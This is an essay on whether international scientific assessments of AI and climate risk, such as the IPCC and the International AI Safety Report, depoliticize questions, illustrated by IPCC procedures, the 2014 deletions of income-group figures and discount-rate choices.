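# International scientific assessments of AI risk and the critique that they depoliticize

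## What does it mean to say that an expert assessment depoliticizes a question?

A scientific assessment is a report in which experts judge the state of existing research on a subject for people who have to make decisions about it. Governments usually request the report, directly or through an international organization. The experts read what others have published, decide how far to trust it, and write down what it supports, how confident they are, and what is still unknown. They do not do new research for the report.

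The best-known body of this kind is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. According to Pearce and Mahony's *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2023), thousands of volunteer scientists produce the IPCC's reports about every six years, working in three groups on the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and ways of limiting climate change. Government delegates approve the summaries line by line. The IPCC requires its reports to be policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, meaning that they should inform a choice without recommending one.

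Two newer projects do similar work on artificial intelligence. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the British government's 2023 summit on AI risk at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and its full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do, or be adapted to do, a wide variety of tasks. The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its forty experts, who published their first report on 1 July 2026. The panel has adopted the IPCC's rule against prescribing policy.

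Pearce and Mahony's study of the IPCC is subtitled "Transferable Model or Cautionary Tale". One reason for caution is the charge that such bodies depoliticize the questions they handle. To depoliticize a choice is to move it from open political dispute into a domain that people treat as technical or settled, or to make it seem that there is no political choice to make.

Suppose a minister asks a panel whether companies should be free to publish powerful AI models in full, so that anyone can run and alter them. Researchers can study how often people misuse such models and how much universities and small firms gain from them. How much misuse a society should accept in return for those gains is a value conflict, a disagreement about what matters or who should bear a burden, and more evidence alone cannot settle it. The panel depoliticizes the minister's question if it leaves readers believing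 that research has answered all of it, instead of letting them see which part research has answered and which part is still theirs to argue about.

### Where the concept comes from

British political scientists developed the concept of depoliticization to describe what ministers do. One of their standard cases is the Labour government's decision in 1997 to let the Bank of England set interest rates, which the finance minister had set until then. Interest rates still made some people richer and others poorer, but voters with expensive mortgages could no longer blame the minister so easily. Peter Burnham's 2001 definition of depoliticization as "placing at one remove the political character of decision-making", which Toplišek quotes in *Rethinking (De)Politicisation in Liberalism*, fits this case well. Burnham (2015), in *Depoliticisation*, adds that state managers who do this may paradoxically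 tighten their control. They can continue an unpopular policy while the public blames somebody else.

Flinders and Buller's *Depoliticisation* (2006) groups the ways of depoliticizing a question into three tactics. A government uses the institutional tactic when it sets broad goals and hands the day-to-day decisions to a formally independent body, as with the Bank. It uses the rule-based tactic when it binds itself to an explicit rule, such as a ceiling on borrowing or a fixed exchange rate, and cites that rule in response to complaints. In preference-shaping, which needs no new body or rule, politicians persuade the public that a matter is beyond any government's control; the usual example is the claim that globalization leaves no alternative to low taxes on business. Flinders and Buller thought that under all three tactics the politics continued in a different place, usually one with fewer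 people watching.

Colin Hay extended the idea of depoliticization from ministers to society in his 2007 book *Why We Hate Politics*. He defined politics as "the capacity for agency and deliberation in situations of genuine collective or social choice" (quoted in Leighton, *Why We Hate politics by Colin Hay*). On that definition, an issue can fall into one of four areas. In the realm of necessity, people think nothing can be done about it. In the private sphere, individuals deal with it themselves. In the public sphere, people argue about it together, and in the governmental sphere, the state makes decisions on it. Politicization moves an issue from necessity toward government, and depoliticization moves it the other way. When a government stops regulating some form of pollution and encourages shoppers to buy greener products, it moves the issue from the governmental sphere to the private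 one, although the pollution is the same as before.

*Rethinking depoliticisation* (Wood and Flinders, 2014) then named each downward step, and Wood explains the steps in a blog post of the same title. Governmental depoliticization is delegation to technocrats and agencies. Societal depoliticization happens when journalists, interest groups and politicians stop discussing an issue, so that it is no longer a public matter. Discursive depoliticization happens when people talk about an issue as fate, or discuss only one possible response to it. Wood's examples are a heated debate on immigration in which the only policy anyone mentions is reducing it, and a lively debate on climate change in which nobody suggests that humans can do anything about it.

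These writers disagree about how broadly to define depoliticization. Burnham prefers to reserve the word for a strategy of governing, and complains that wider uses end in the bland assertion that depoliticization is everywhere. Hay (2014), in *Depoliticisation as process, governance as practice*, replied to the newer work that the older theory could already explain how issues move in both directions. Toplišek objects that Hay's ladder records where an issue goes but leaves out the ideology and interests that push it there. The most useful part of Toplišek's chapter for understanding expert panels may be a remark by the Swedish sociologist Ulf Himmelstrand, who in 1962 saw politics turning into "a dull, technical discussion about means for promoting goals questioned by none". Critics say something close to this about assessments.

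### Which forms an expert panel could fit

An assessment panel only partly fits the institutional tactic. A central bank makes binding decisions, but the IPCC cannot oblige any country to cut its emissions, and neither of the AI bodies can oblige a company to do anything. Governments delegate only the task of describing the problem, which includes what counts as a risk, how large it is and which responses deserve consideration. Critics who write as though panels governed overstate their power. Still, panels describe the problem before the options reach a parliament, and people without research credentials find that description hard to contest. Burnham's paradox also applies. When governments choose the questions and approve the summary, they keep a good deal of control over a document that most readers will assume is the work of scientists alone.

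The rule-based tactic comes in later, if at all, when governments turn a number from a report into a limit, such as a temperature or the amount of computing power above which a developer has to notify a regulator. Researchers can estimate what happens on either side of the number, but where the limit should go also depends on whose losses count. A minister who defends the limit as a scientific finding hides that part of the decision.

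The evidence on societal depoliticization does not favor the critics. In De Pryck and Hulme's (2022) edited volume on the IPCC, Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist review research on the panel's influence (Part V). They cite a 1998 study by Shardul Agrawala, which concluded that the IPCC had created and sustained public concern about climate change. Agrawala also took the fossil fuel industry's funding of lobby groups to attack the panel's reports as indirect evidence of its influence. Other researchers doubt how much of this can be traced to the IPCC, but few people would say that its reports made the climate a private matter that nobody discusses. A panel can therefore politicize an issue in one respect and depoliticize it in another. Wood allows for this combination, in which an arm's-length body controls policy on IVF or prostitution while the public still argues loudly about it.

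Preference-shaping and discursive depoliticization fit expert panels best, since panels work by describing. If a panel's authors present the spread of AI as something societies can only adapt to, they treat the pace of development as inevitable rather than a matter of choice. They do the same on a smaller scale if they discuss only one kind of response. This can happen without a conspiracy, because authors who are asked to summarize the literature tend to reproduce its assumptions.

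The charge needs a limit, though, or it will apply to every sentence a scientist writes. *Politicizing science* (Brown, 2015) offers one by distinguishing things that are political, because they have political origins or effects, from politics as an activity people engage in. "Not everything political is politics", Brown writes, just as food is edible even while nobody is eating it. A panel's categories may well be political in this sense without harming democratic debate, because nobody objects to them or because anybody who does can easily say so. The critique has force when the form of a report makes it harder to see a choice that people would dispute if they saw it.

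### The linear model, and why researchers reject it

The idea of a neutral assessment relies on a view of science and policy that its critics call the linear model. In this model, researchers first establish the facts, at a distance from politics. Experts then agree on a summary and pass it to decision-makers, who have less room to disagree when they act on it. Political action therefore requires prior knowledge. If the model is right, the depoliticization critique has little force, because values enter only at the last stage, when elected people are in charge.

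Scholars in science and technology studies, the field that examines how researchers make knowledge and how the rest of society uses it, largely reject the linear picture. In the linear account of the IPCC's history, its first report in 1990 led to the UN climate convention of 1992, the second to the Kyoto Protocol, the third to a focus on adaptation, the fourth to the 2 °C target and the fifth to the Paris Agreement. Lidskog and Sundqvist call this far too simple, because too many things besides knowledge influence climate policy for anyone to separate cause from effect. They cite Kari De Pryck, who found that people claim these links more often than they show them. Science and policy aren't separate stages either, since governments decide on the IPCC's reports and approve them. Lidskog and Sundqvist want the IPCC to acknowledge this close interaction instead of denying it.

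A further objection is that more science may not reduce the disagreement. Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, opens with the American presidential election of 2000, which hung on a few hundred votes in Florida. Who had more votes looks like a technical question, yet the courts, rather than a better count, ended the dispute. He gives three reasons why environmental research tends to get drawn into political fights. Nature is complicated enough to supply each side with its own body of respectable facts. Disciplines look at a problem in different ways, some of which suit one set of values better than another. And what people call uncertainty is often several good bodies of research that don't fit together, so further studies can add to it.

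Sarewitz accepts that science can bring a controversy into focus, for example by documenting the rise of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, but he insists that the controversy exists only because people's values and interests also conflict. This is a strong claim, and his choice of cases favors it. Climate change, genetically modified food and nuclear waste are disputes that decades of research failed to end. A dispute that one good measurement ended in its first year would not have become famous enough to be picked as an example. His argument shows that evidence often fails to settle questions of this kind, not that it never does. And without the measurements of rising greenhouse gases, there would have been nothing to argue about.

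Meanwhile, people fight out the value conflict as a conflict over facts. A contributor to *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes science as a poor stand-in for deeper arguments, such as those over capitalism and the environment or the role of expertise in a democracy, because the debate is often open only to people with credentials. Adler (2007), reviewing a book by the political scientist Roger Pielke, reports that Pielke calls the attempt to resolve policy disputes through technical expertise instead of politics "scientization." Pielke thinks it has helped cause the politicization of science that scientists complain about. His example is the fight over Bjørn Lomborg's book *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, in which scientists entered a political conflict and conducted it in the language of science.

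The critics need to show only that some value judgements enter during the stage that the linear model reserves for facts, so that elected representatives never get to consider them as judgements. Some people go too far and conclude from the model's failure that science is entirely political. Brown finds this a poor guide, and he cites Bruno Latour, a founding figure of the field, who thought the slogan "everything is political" so broad as to be meaningless. An assessment's figure for measured warming can be right or wrong, whatever its authors' politics.

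### Depoliticization as praise

Many people who talk about depoliticization are recommending it. Flinders and Buller noted in 2006 that ministers, think tanks and pressure groups were proposing it as a solution to policy problems, and that the World Bank and the United Nations were promoting it to developing countries as a way to strengthen the state and win credibility with markets. The argument, familiar from central banking, is that politicians facing an election have reasons to make bad long-term decisions, so some decisions are better kept away from them.

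Another version comes from diplomacy. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024), a comment from the London foreign policy institute, recommended talks between scientists because they "can depoliticize" global conversations about AI safety. States disagree about what safety is. Canada, the United States, Britain and the European Union had models built on risk, rights and democratic values, while China defined the risks more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security. On this view, negotiations between states cannot escape politicization, but scientists do better because they work from evidence and are more comfortable than political leaders with admitting uncertainty. Chatham House cited the IPCC as a strong example. It also cited the interim edition of the AI Safety Report, published in May 2024 with contributions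 from scientists from 30 countries, including China and Saudi Arabia, and a March 2024 meeting in Beijing at which Western and Chinese scientists discussed red lines for AI.

Chatham House added caveats that resemble the critics' arguments. It said that scientific venues are not free of political influence, that some scientists bring political bias to their work, and that policymakers can co-opt independent expertise, reframe it or blame it.

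The two uses of "depoliticize" refer to different conflicts. Chatham House wanted to set aside the rivalry between states so that a conversation could happen, while the critics worry about taking a choice away from citizens. One report can do both, and may do so by the same means. Scientists from Beijing and Washington can sign one text partly because it passes over what their governments disagree about. The interim AI Safety Report did not push a single definition of safety, which Chatham House counted in its favour. A critic should object if the report treats safety as a plain technical term, because that closes the dispute without an argument, but not if it tells readers that states define safety differently and explains why that matters.

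### Four questions that can test the charge

The critique can be checked against a particular panel, because anyone can examine the panel's mandate, procedures and published text, but it is nearly impossible to check as a general claim about experts. Four questions cover most of what the critics say.

Whoever sets the panel's questions decides which parts of a subject the experts will examine and which they will leave out, however good the research on them is. According to Lidskog and Sundqvist, governments asked the IPCC, as part of the 2015 Paris Agreement, to compare the effects of 1.5 °C and 2 °C of warming and to describe ways of staying within those limits. Few researchers had studied how to reach 1.5 °C, so the IPCC's authors had little to summarize and did more than usual to formulate proposals themselves. The request moved them towards prescribing, despite their rule against it.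 A fair reply to complaints about this is that governments are engaging in politics when they choose the questions, and some of those governments answer to voters. The reply is weaker where a few states choose the questions, or where officials choose them out of public view.

It also matters whether the published text includes expert dissent. A consensus, in an assessment, is the wording that a group of experts agrees to publish together, and it can differ from what each member believes. Chatham House made the case for consensus in a heading, "Scientific consensus has power". According to Lidskog and Sundqvist, David Victor, who helped to run a chapter of the IPCC's fifth report as a coordinating lead author, said that the wish for consensus and the avoidance of controversial topics had made the IPCC increasingly irrelevant to climate policy. A missing minority view proves little by itself,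 because panels should drop weak claims. One has to find out why it was left out, usually from drafts, reviewers' comments or the recollections of people who were in the room.

A panel that lists the most serious risks of AI has ranked deaths against lost jobs, and harm now against harm in thirty years, whether or not its members discussed the ranking. Deciding that the evidence for a claim is strong enough also depends partly on how bad it would be to wrongly accept or wrongly reject it, a problem philosophers call inductive risk. Every assessment requires such value judgements, so critics can't reasonably blame authors for making them, but they can reasonably ask authors to state them where a reader with other values would notice. Sarewitz thought that bringing hidden value disputes into the open was probably crucial to turning such controversies into successful democratic action.

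The last thing to look for is whether the panel names the options it excluded. A panel cannot assess proposals that nobody has studied, but readers tend to take an expert list as the full range of what is possible. Lidskog and Sundqvist found this problem in the 2018 report on 1.5 °C. Its four illustrative pathways differ in energy use and sources, but all assume that economies can keep growing while emissions fall, and none proposes a radical change in the economic and social order. The panel recognized that one technology on which many pathways rely, burning plant matter for energy and storing the carbon underground, was unproven and carried substantial risks, but it did not use those risks to judge any pathway. A few sentences on which futures were left out, and who decided to leave them out, would have made clear to a finance ministry that the four pathways were a selection.

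## How does the IPCC turn disagreement into agreed text?

Governments take part at the start and end of an IPCC report, and scientists write it in between. They disagree about what the report should cover, what the evidence supports, where description turns into advice and how to word the summary. The IPCC has a written procedure for handling these disagreements. It revised the procedure in Kampala, Uganda, in response to an outside review that followed the discovery of errors in the 2007 assessment (IPCC, 2011).

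### Outline, authors and drafts

An IPCC report starts with a scoping meeting, where scientists, officials and other users of the reports draft an outline. The member governments then decide whether they want the report, and agree on its scope, chapters, schedule and budget. In *Processes*, part of De Pryck and Hulme's book (2022), Kari De Pryck shows that delegates already argue over single words at this stage. They consider how different audiences might read a term and whether other policy documents use it. Oil-producing countries have opposed references to "fossil fuel" to draw attention away from the main drivers of climate change. Delegates have also fought over "nationally determined contributions", the pledges countries make under the Paris Agreement, because of unresolved conflicts in the treaty talks. The outline contains only chapter titles and brief notes, so authors still have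 considerable freedom in how they treat each topic.

Each working group's bureau, a small committee of experts elected by governments, chooses the authors. It picks mostly from lists supplied by governments and participating organizations, but it may add people known for their publications. It must aim for a range of scientific views and regions, a mix of newcomers and veterans, and a balance of men and women. Each team should include at least one author from a developing country, and normally two or more.

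The authors write a first draft from published research, most of it peer-reviewed. Under IPCC procedures, they should clearly identify differing views that have significant scientific or technical support, along with the arguments for them. Experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. Two to four review editors per chapter check that the authors deal with the comments properly. The IPCC received more than 38,000 comments for its 2014 report on limiting emissions.

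De Pryck thinks most government comments make the text clearer, and many are mundane. In the published comments on the final draft of the 2014 summary, for example, one reader complained that FOLU and AFOLU, two acronyms about land use, sound too much alike. The IPCC keeps drafts confidential during the work but afterwards publishes them with the comments and the authors' replies, so a patient reader can learn a good deal about how a disputed passage reached its final form.

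### The vocabulary of uncertainty

IPCC authors must agree on how far to trust a finding, and they express this with terms from a fixed list. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales of these terms, which the IPCC used again for its sixth assessment.

The confidence scale is qualitative. Each chapter team rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rates the agreement as low, medium or high. The team then uses both ratings to assign one of five confidence levels: very low, low, medium, high or very high. There is no formula for this step, so two teams with the same ratings could arrive at different levels. If the evidence is limited and the agreement low, the team reports the two ratings without a confidence level.

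The likelihood scale is for outcomes to which the authors can attach a probability, whether from statistics, model results or a survey of experts.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use a few terms from the 2007 assessment, such as "extremely likely" for 95–100%. The categories overlap, and "likely" covers probabilities from two in three to certainty. The two scales are also easy to confuse, partly because the IPCC once gave numbers to both. In the IPCC's *Communication of uncertainty in the Working Group II Fourth Assessment*, "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. Mastrandrea and colleagues told authors to stop reading confidence as a probability.

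Their guidance also touches on inductive risk, although they do not use the term. They point out that authors can construct a finding to avoid either false positives or false negatives, and that this choice affects which information the finding emphasizes. They leave the choice to the authors. They also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion. Because a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving, they advise authors to consider reporting both.

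A standard vocabulary makes it harder for authors to hide a weak finding behind a vague word. Jessica O'Reilly discusses its drawbacks in her chapter for De Pryck and Hulme. A "key finding" needs a term from one of the scales, so scholarship that interprets people's experience instead of measuring something, including much of anthropology, tends not to count as key. Delegates have also learned to use the vocabulary tactically. When governments met online in 2021 to approve the summary of the physical science report, the Saudi delegation objected to "unequivocally" and to "dominant", the latter because it was not a calibrated term. The authors kept "unequivocally", but applied it to the warming of the atmosphere, ocean and land instead of the climate system. The German delegation, by contrast, asked why the authors had called it "virtually certain" that land would go on warming more than the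 ocean surface, instead of stating it as a fact. The authors answered that natural variability could hide the difference for a while.

### The sea-level range of 2007

Calibrated terms help when authors agree on what to estimate, but in 2007 the IPCC's sea-level experts did not. They projected a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the end of the century, and noted that this range left out rapid changes in the flow of ice from the polar ice sheets into the sea. Research on these changes was new, modellers approached them in different ways, and the experts could not agree on how much they would add. Despite the note, a reader could easily mistake 0.59 metres for the worst case, when it was only the top of the range for the processes the experts could agree on.

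According to Hulme's *Scientific Consensus-seeking* (2022), the climate scientist James Hansen blamed the need for consensus, and what he called "scientific reticence", for projections he found troublingly low. In the same year as Hansen, Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that governments now needed a full exploration of the uncertainties more than another agreed statement. O'Reilly gives a practical reason: engineers build very different levees depending on whether they plan for the middle or the upper end of a range, and a city whose levees are too low may not find out until it floods.

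The authors probably did not think they were making a value judgement. They had a number they could defend and a process they could not yet quantify, and many scientists would have done the same. But leaving a possible danger out of an estimate avoids the risk of overstating it at the risk of understating it. Coastal residents might weigh those errors differently from researchers, who could lose their reputations by raising a false alarm.

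Keynyn Brysse and colleagues looked for the same habit in a range of IPCC projections and concluded in 2013 that the IPCC's way of working makes its authors tend to err "on the side of least drama". This is evidence against the common accusation that the IPCC is alarmist. It is less useful for judging any single estimate, because a tendency across past projections does not show how far to adjust the next one. Authors who tried to compensate by leaning towards drama would only replace one unstated preference with another.

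The IPCC responded. Mastrandrea and colleagues encouraged the next assessment's authors to report the tails of a distribution, its unlikely extremes, and to describe them in words if they had no numbers. The disagreement over ice has lasted longer. The 2021 report's authors still had only low confidence in whether, and how fast, the Antarctic ice sheets might contribute substantially to sea-level rise.

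### Why the IPCC seeks consensus

Hulme traces the wish for a single agreed view to the belief that the same evidence leads trained scientists to the same conclusion. On this belief, if a panel is divided, either it has not tried hard enough or somebody's personal values have got in the way. John Houghton, who co-chaired the working group on the physical science, wrote in the foreword to the 1990 report that the authors had been unable to accommodate a minority of opinions. He added that peer review had produced a high degree of consensus and that the assessment was therefore authoritative.

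People came to treat the number of participants as a sign of how strong the agreement was. In 2007 the IPCC advertised its report by listing those involved, including more than 2,500 expert reviewers, 450 lead authors and 130 countries. Two years later Kevin Rudd, the Australian prime minister, cited 4,000 scientists and accused politicians of intellectual dishonesty for speaking of an unfolding debate.

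Consensus has been useful. Hulme mentions the IPCC's early estimate of climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C set the scientific terms of the policy debate, and negotiators could hardly have worked with a dozen competing figures. Even this has a drawback, since Mastrandrea and colleagues caution that experts can stick to earlier values more closely than the evidence justifies.

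The larger problem is that the IPCC's authority is tied to unanimity. If people trust the IPCC because its experts agree, an opponent needs only one credible dissenter to attack it. Hulme observes that many of the IPCC's critics share its assumption that proper science ends in unanimous consent. Authors therefore have a reason to agree too early and to hide their remaining differences. He points out that court rulings carry authority without unanimity, and reports that some scholars think officially published minority opinions would strengthen trust in the IPCC by showing that dissenters had received a fair hearing. The IPCC already allows minority reports on its summaries, but authors and governments rarely use them.

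Expert agreement also means different things in different fields. Hulme cites the philosopher Boaz Miller, who thinks that a consensus is a sign of knowledge only if the experts share standards of evidence, the experts have diverse backgrounds, and different lines of evidence converge. The evidence converges well on the finding that humans are warming the climate. It converges much less on claims about how thawing Arctic sea ice affects the weather further south, and an agreed sentence about those claims mostly records the strongest statement the group was willing to make together.

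### Burning embers

Reviewers also disagree about whether a statement belongs in a scientific report. IPCC reports may not prescribe policy, but the principles that the IPCC (1998) adopted let them deal objectively with factors relevant to particular policies, which leaves room for argument. Authors faced this problem with the 1992 UN climate convention, in which governments promised to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate system without defining how much interference was dangerous.

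One chapter of the 2001 assessment included a diagram that became known as the burning embers. Its bands of colour show how different kinds of harm grow as the temperature rises, and they blur into one another to show that the boundaries are uncertain and depend partly on expert judgement. The experts who drew it hoped to judge only what happens at each level of warming and to leave policymakers to decide, using the diagram, what counted as dangerous.

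Reviewers did not accept that the tasks were separate. A US government reviewer thought that even implying there was enough evidence to judge danger came too close to prescribing policy. Others complained that the diagram put the start of dangerous impacts much too high. When the chapter came up again for the 2007 assessment, a US reviewer found it far too normative, verging on the "theological". A German reviewer wanted the authors to engage more closely with 2 °C, then emerging as a political target. For the 2014 version, the authors proposed relating the diagram to 1.5 and 2 °C. At the approval meeting, Britain, supported by Slovenia, proposed removing the dotted lines from the figure to appear scientifically neutral.

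Martin Mahony discusses the diagram in his chapter for De Pryck and Hulme and concludes that authors and governments have to keep renegotiating the boundary between relevance and prescription. The reviewers' positions support his conclusion. Leaving danger undefined suits a government that has not accepted any temperature limit, and organizing the evidence around 2 °C suits a government that favours that limit, so the authors could not have drawn a version that was neutral between the two.

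For a critic worried about hidden politics, this is nonetheless one of the IPCC's better moments. The authors said openly that they were making value judgements. Some people praised them for this, while others thought any such judgement broke the rule on neutrality. Readers who disagreed with the shading could at least see what they were disagreeing with. If the authors had followed the strictest reviewers, they would have left danger out and given readers less to dispute.

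### What governments deleted in 2014

Governments accept the long chapters of a report as a whole, which means they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced, but they approve the Summary for Policymakers, the short text at the front, line by line. The scientists who chair the working group are responsible for the draft summary. Delegates then spend about a week on it while the authors answer questions from a podium. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak. If the plenary gets stuck, the chair sends the dispute to a contact group led by two delegates, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

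According to the IPCC's principles, when consensus is impossible, the text should represent differing scientific views, and the report of the meeting should record differences over policy. De Pryck finds that delegates dislike seeing their country named in a summary and ask to put their reservations in the minutes. They can also agree to delete disputed text.

Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) describes in detail one such meeting, in Berlin, where representatives of 107 governments approved the summary on limiting emissions. Much of the bargaining changed little. For example, the draft attributed 80% of the growth in emissions between 2000 and 2010 to burning fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia and several other countries wanted to count from 1970, which the Saudi delegate said would lower the share. Rajendra Pachauri, who chaired the IPCC, warned that suppressing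 facts would be a "dereliction" of its responsibility. The delegates agreed on a sentence attributing about 78% of the increase since 1970 to carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industrial processes, and a similar percentage of the increase since 2000.

A dispute over a footnote did more to obscure a political choice. The authors had added up different greenhouse gases by converting them into amounts of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect over 100 years. Methane would count for more over a shorter period. Brazil asked for a sentence from the physical science report stating that the choice of metric and period involves value judgements. The United States proposed instead that the best metric depends on which aspects of climate change people consider most important. The delegates agreed that all metrics have "limitations and uncertainties", and referred readers elsewhere for the details.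 This wording makes a choice about what matters look like a technical shortcoming. The same delegates did approve a paragraph acknowledging that climate policy involves value judgements and ethical considerations.

The worst conflict was over which countries had caused the growth in emissions. The authors had grouped countries by the World Bank's four income classes. They explained that income was the most important determinant of emissions among the indicators they had assessed, that researchers commonly used it, and that four groups kept the countries within each group similar. Several developing countries objected that the World Bank had not made its classes with climate in mind, that sorting countries by their income at one point in time biased the results, and that income did not "capture history". Some delegates alleged political manipulation of the science. Opponents proposed other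 groupings, such as developed and developing countries or five world regions, but the authors replied that these would hide the poorest countries, whose emissions remained low.

Governments were negotiating a new climate agreement, due in 2015, and each graph could strengthen some governments' bargaining positions. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the graph of total emissions by income group might suggest ambitious targets for China and other emerging economies. The graph of emissions per person might suggest them for the United States, other rich countries and the Gulf states.

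After three days, the authors offered to drop the word "income" everywhere except in a footnote on method, but that failed too. On Friday evening Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the scientists chairing the working group, told the plenary that there was no consensus. The delegates agreed to delete four draft figures, three by income group and one by region. They could not agree on new wording for the accompanying text, so they deleted that as well, including two paragraphs. China, India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Egypt then objected to keeping references to the two chapters containing the income groups, and the delegates deleted those too. Germany tried and failed to restore a sentence noting that ten countries produced about 70% of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry in 2010. The three figures left in that part of the summary break emissions down by gas, by economic sector and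 by drivers such as population growth, and none shows which countries the emissions came from.

Some of the people involved described this as politics overriding science, which is only partly right. Carbon Brief quotes the economist Robert Stavins, an author of the report, who was surprised at how freely governments insisted on changes for purely political reasons. But the objectors had a point, since any way of grouping countries emphasizes some responsibilities and plays down others. The income classes highlighted the recent growth of middle-income countries but left out who had emitted most in the past. The authors' assurance that the groups were for presentation only would hardly comfort a government that expected the graph to be used in the treaty talks.

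The delegates removed the subject, and then the references that would have led a reader back to it, instead of adding a second grouping beside the contestable one or recording the objection in a footnote, as the IPCC's principles allow. The summary therefore fails to record either the dissent or what was left out. The governments depoliticized the text, and the experts resisted.

Three articles in *Science* that July drew different lessons. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014) reports that Edenhofer and his colleague Jan Minx see scientists as mapmakers who chart routes to alternative climate goals, and policymakers as navigators who choose among them. Edenhofer denied that the text had become a summary *by* policymakers. He thought the real difficulty was that facts and values are entangled, which better procedures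 would not change. David Victor, the critic of the IPCC's wish for consensus, wrote another of the articles with Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi, and told National Geographic (2014) that he saw no way to fix the problem.

### The case for government approval

Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, who had also worked on the report, defended the approval process in the third of these articles, *Political implications of data presentation* (2014). As the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) summarizes their argument, approving a text gives governments an ownership of it that they do not have of the chapters, and this distinguishes the IPCC from the many bodies that publish technical reports. Shutting governments out would probably make the summary less relevant to policy.

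Pachauri made the same case at a UN summit in 2009, saying that all the governments of the world had approved the latest assessment and therefore had "full ownership" of it. De Pryck writes that states are generally expected not to dispute a finding in the treaty negotiations once they have approved it. This helps small countries negotiate with large ones, which justifies a good deal of awkward wording in the approved text.

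Approving a summary does not always bind a government to it. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of the report on 1.5 °C of warming, but had the meeting's record state that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the UN climate conference later that year, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision to "welcome" the report. The four governments evidently thought the text could still matter, since they feared that others would use the report to call for stricter action. Civil society groups have since used the summaries as evidence in lawsuits over climate policy.

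Approval also gives authors some power. De Pryck notes that delegates generally cannot change a statement against the authors' will without exposing the IPCC to severe criticism. The philosopher John Broome describes how governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from another 2014 summary, but became more cooperative once the authors threatened to resign. This power protects better against false statements than against omissions, because a contested sentence needs everybody's agreement to stay in. Readers can therefore trust what a summary says more than its choice of what to include.

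Defenders reply that the omitted material is still available elsewhere. According to PIK, deletions from the summary do not affect the chapters or the Technical Summary, a longer digest that governments do not approve line by line. After the Berlin meeting, the Australian news site RenewEconomy reproduced a graph from the Technical Summary showing that most of the growth in emissions since the 1970s had come from developing countries. Anyone could get the contested data within days, and the deletion drew press coverage that the graphs might never have received.

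This reply is sound, but it helps specialists more than the ministers and journalists the summary is meant for. The chapters can also change after governments have accepted them, because the IPCC allows changes needed to make them consistent with the summary. The authors must list these changes in writing.

Neither the chapters nor the meeting records help identify material that authors hold back on their own. Some authors anticipate governments' objections and decide beforehand which findings they are prepared to defend in the plenary. They leave the rest in the chapters or the Technical Summary, where delegates look less closely. De Pryck calls this self-censorship, though she adds that authors sometimes put a contentious finding in the draft anyway and fight for it. O'Reilly quotes an author, interviewed by another researcher, who was more positive about having to settle a level of confidence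 before moving a statement into the summary and called it a "reality check".

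## Did the IPCC's economic models contain political choices?

The delegates in Berlin could fight over the income groups because they saw them on the graphs. Economists make other choices before a graph exists. To estimate the cost of climate change, or the cheapest way to limit it, they must put numbers on things people value differently, such as a loss to someone not yet born or a death in a poor country. Delegates approve the wording of the results, but few of them ever look at those numbers.

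### What a discount rate decides

Economists usually count a future loss as smaller than the same loss today, and the discount rate sets how much smaller it gets with each year of delay. At 1% a year, $100 of damage 75 years from now counts as $100/1.01^75, or about $47 today. At 5%, it counts as about $2.60. An economist using the lower rate would advise a government to spend $40 now to prevent the damage, while one using the higher rate would advise against spending even $3.

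Part of this choice is factual. A common way to build a discount rate, which goes back to the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, uses three numbers:

discount rate = δ + (η × g)

Here g is the rate at which incomes will grow, a forecast that can turn out right or wrong. The number η is how much less an extra dollar matters to people as they get richer. Researchers can look for hints of it in how people behave, but using it to weigh a loss to one generation against a gain to another is a moral judgement. The last number, δ, gives people's welfare less weight merely because they live later, and no observation of the climate or the economy can show whether that is fair.

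Suppose two economists both expect incomes to grow by 2% a year. One sets δ at zero and η at 1, which gives a discount rate of 2%, so the $100 counts as about $23. The other sets δ at 1% and η at 2, which gives a rate of 5%, so it counts as about $2.60. They agree on every forecast, but the first gives the damage almost nine times as much weight.

Some economists try to avoid the ethical question by taking an observable discount rate from financial markets, where people show how they trade money now against money later. But the people who will suffer the damage in 75 years mostly aren't trading in those markets yet, so applying the market's rate to them takes a further moral judgement. Pachauri, Brutschin and colleagues, many of whom develop the models that the IPCC relies on, concede that the choice of discount rate is "both a technical and ethical decision" in *Advancing representations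 of equity and justice in climate mitigation futures* (2026).

### The price of a death in 1995

Governments did notice one such number. Economists writing a chapter on the social costs of climate change for the IPCC's second assessment expressed deaths in dollars so that they could compare the harm from warming with the cost of preventing it. They used what economists call the value of a statistical life. *The Use of Average Damages*, part of the IPCC's 2001 assessment, gives an example. If each of 100,000 people would pay $10 to cut their risk of dying by one in 100,000, they would together pay $1 million for a measure that saves one life on average, so the value of a statistical life is $1 million.

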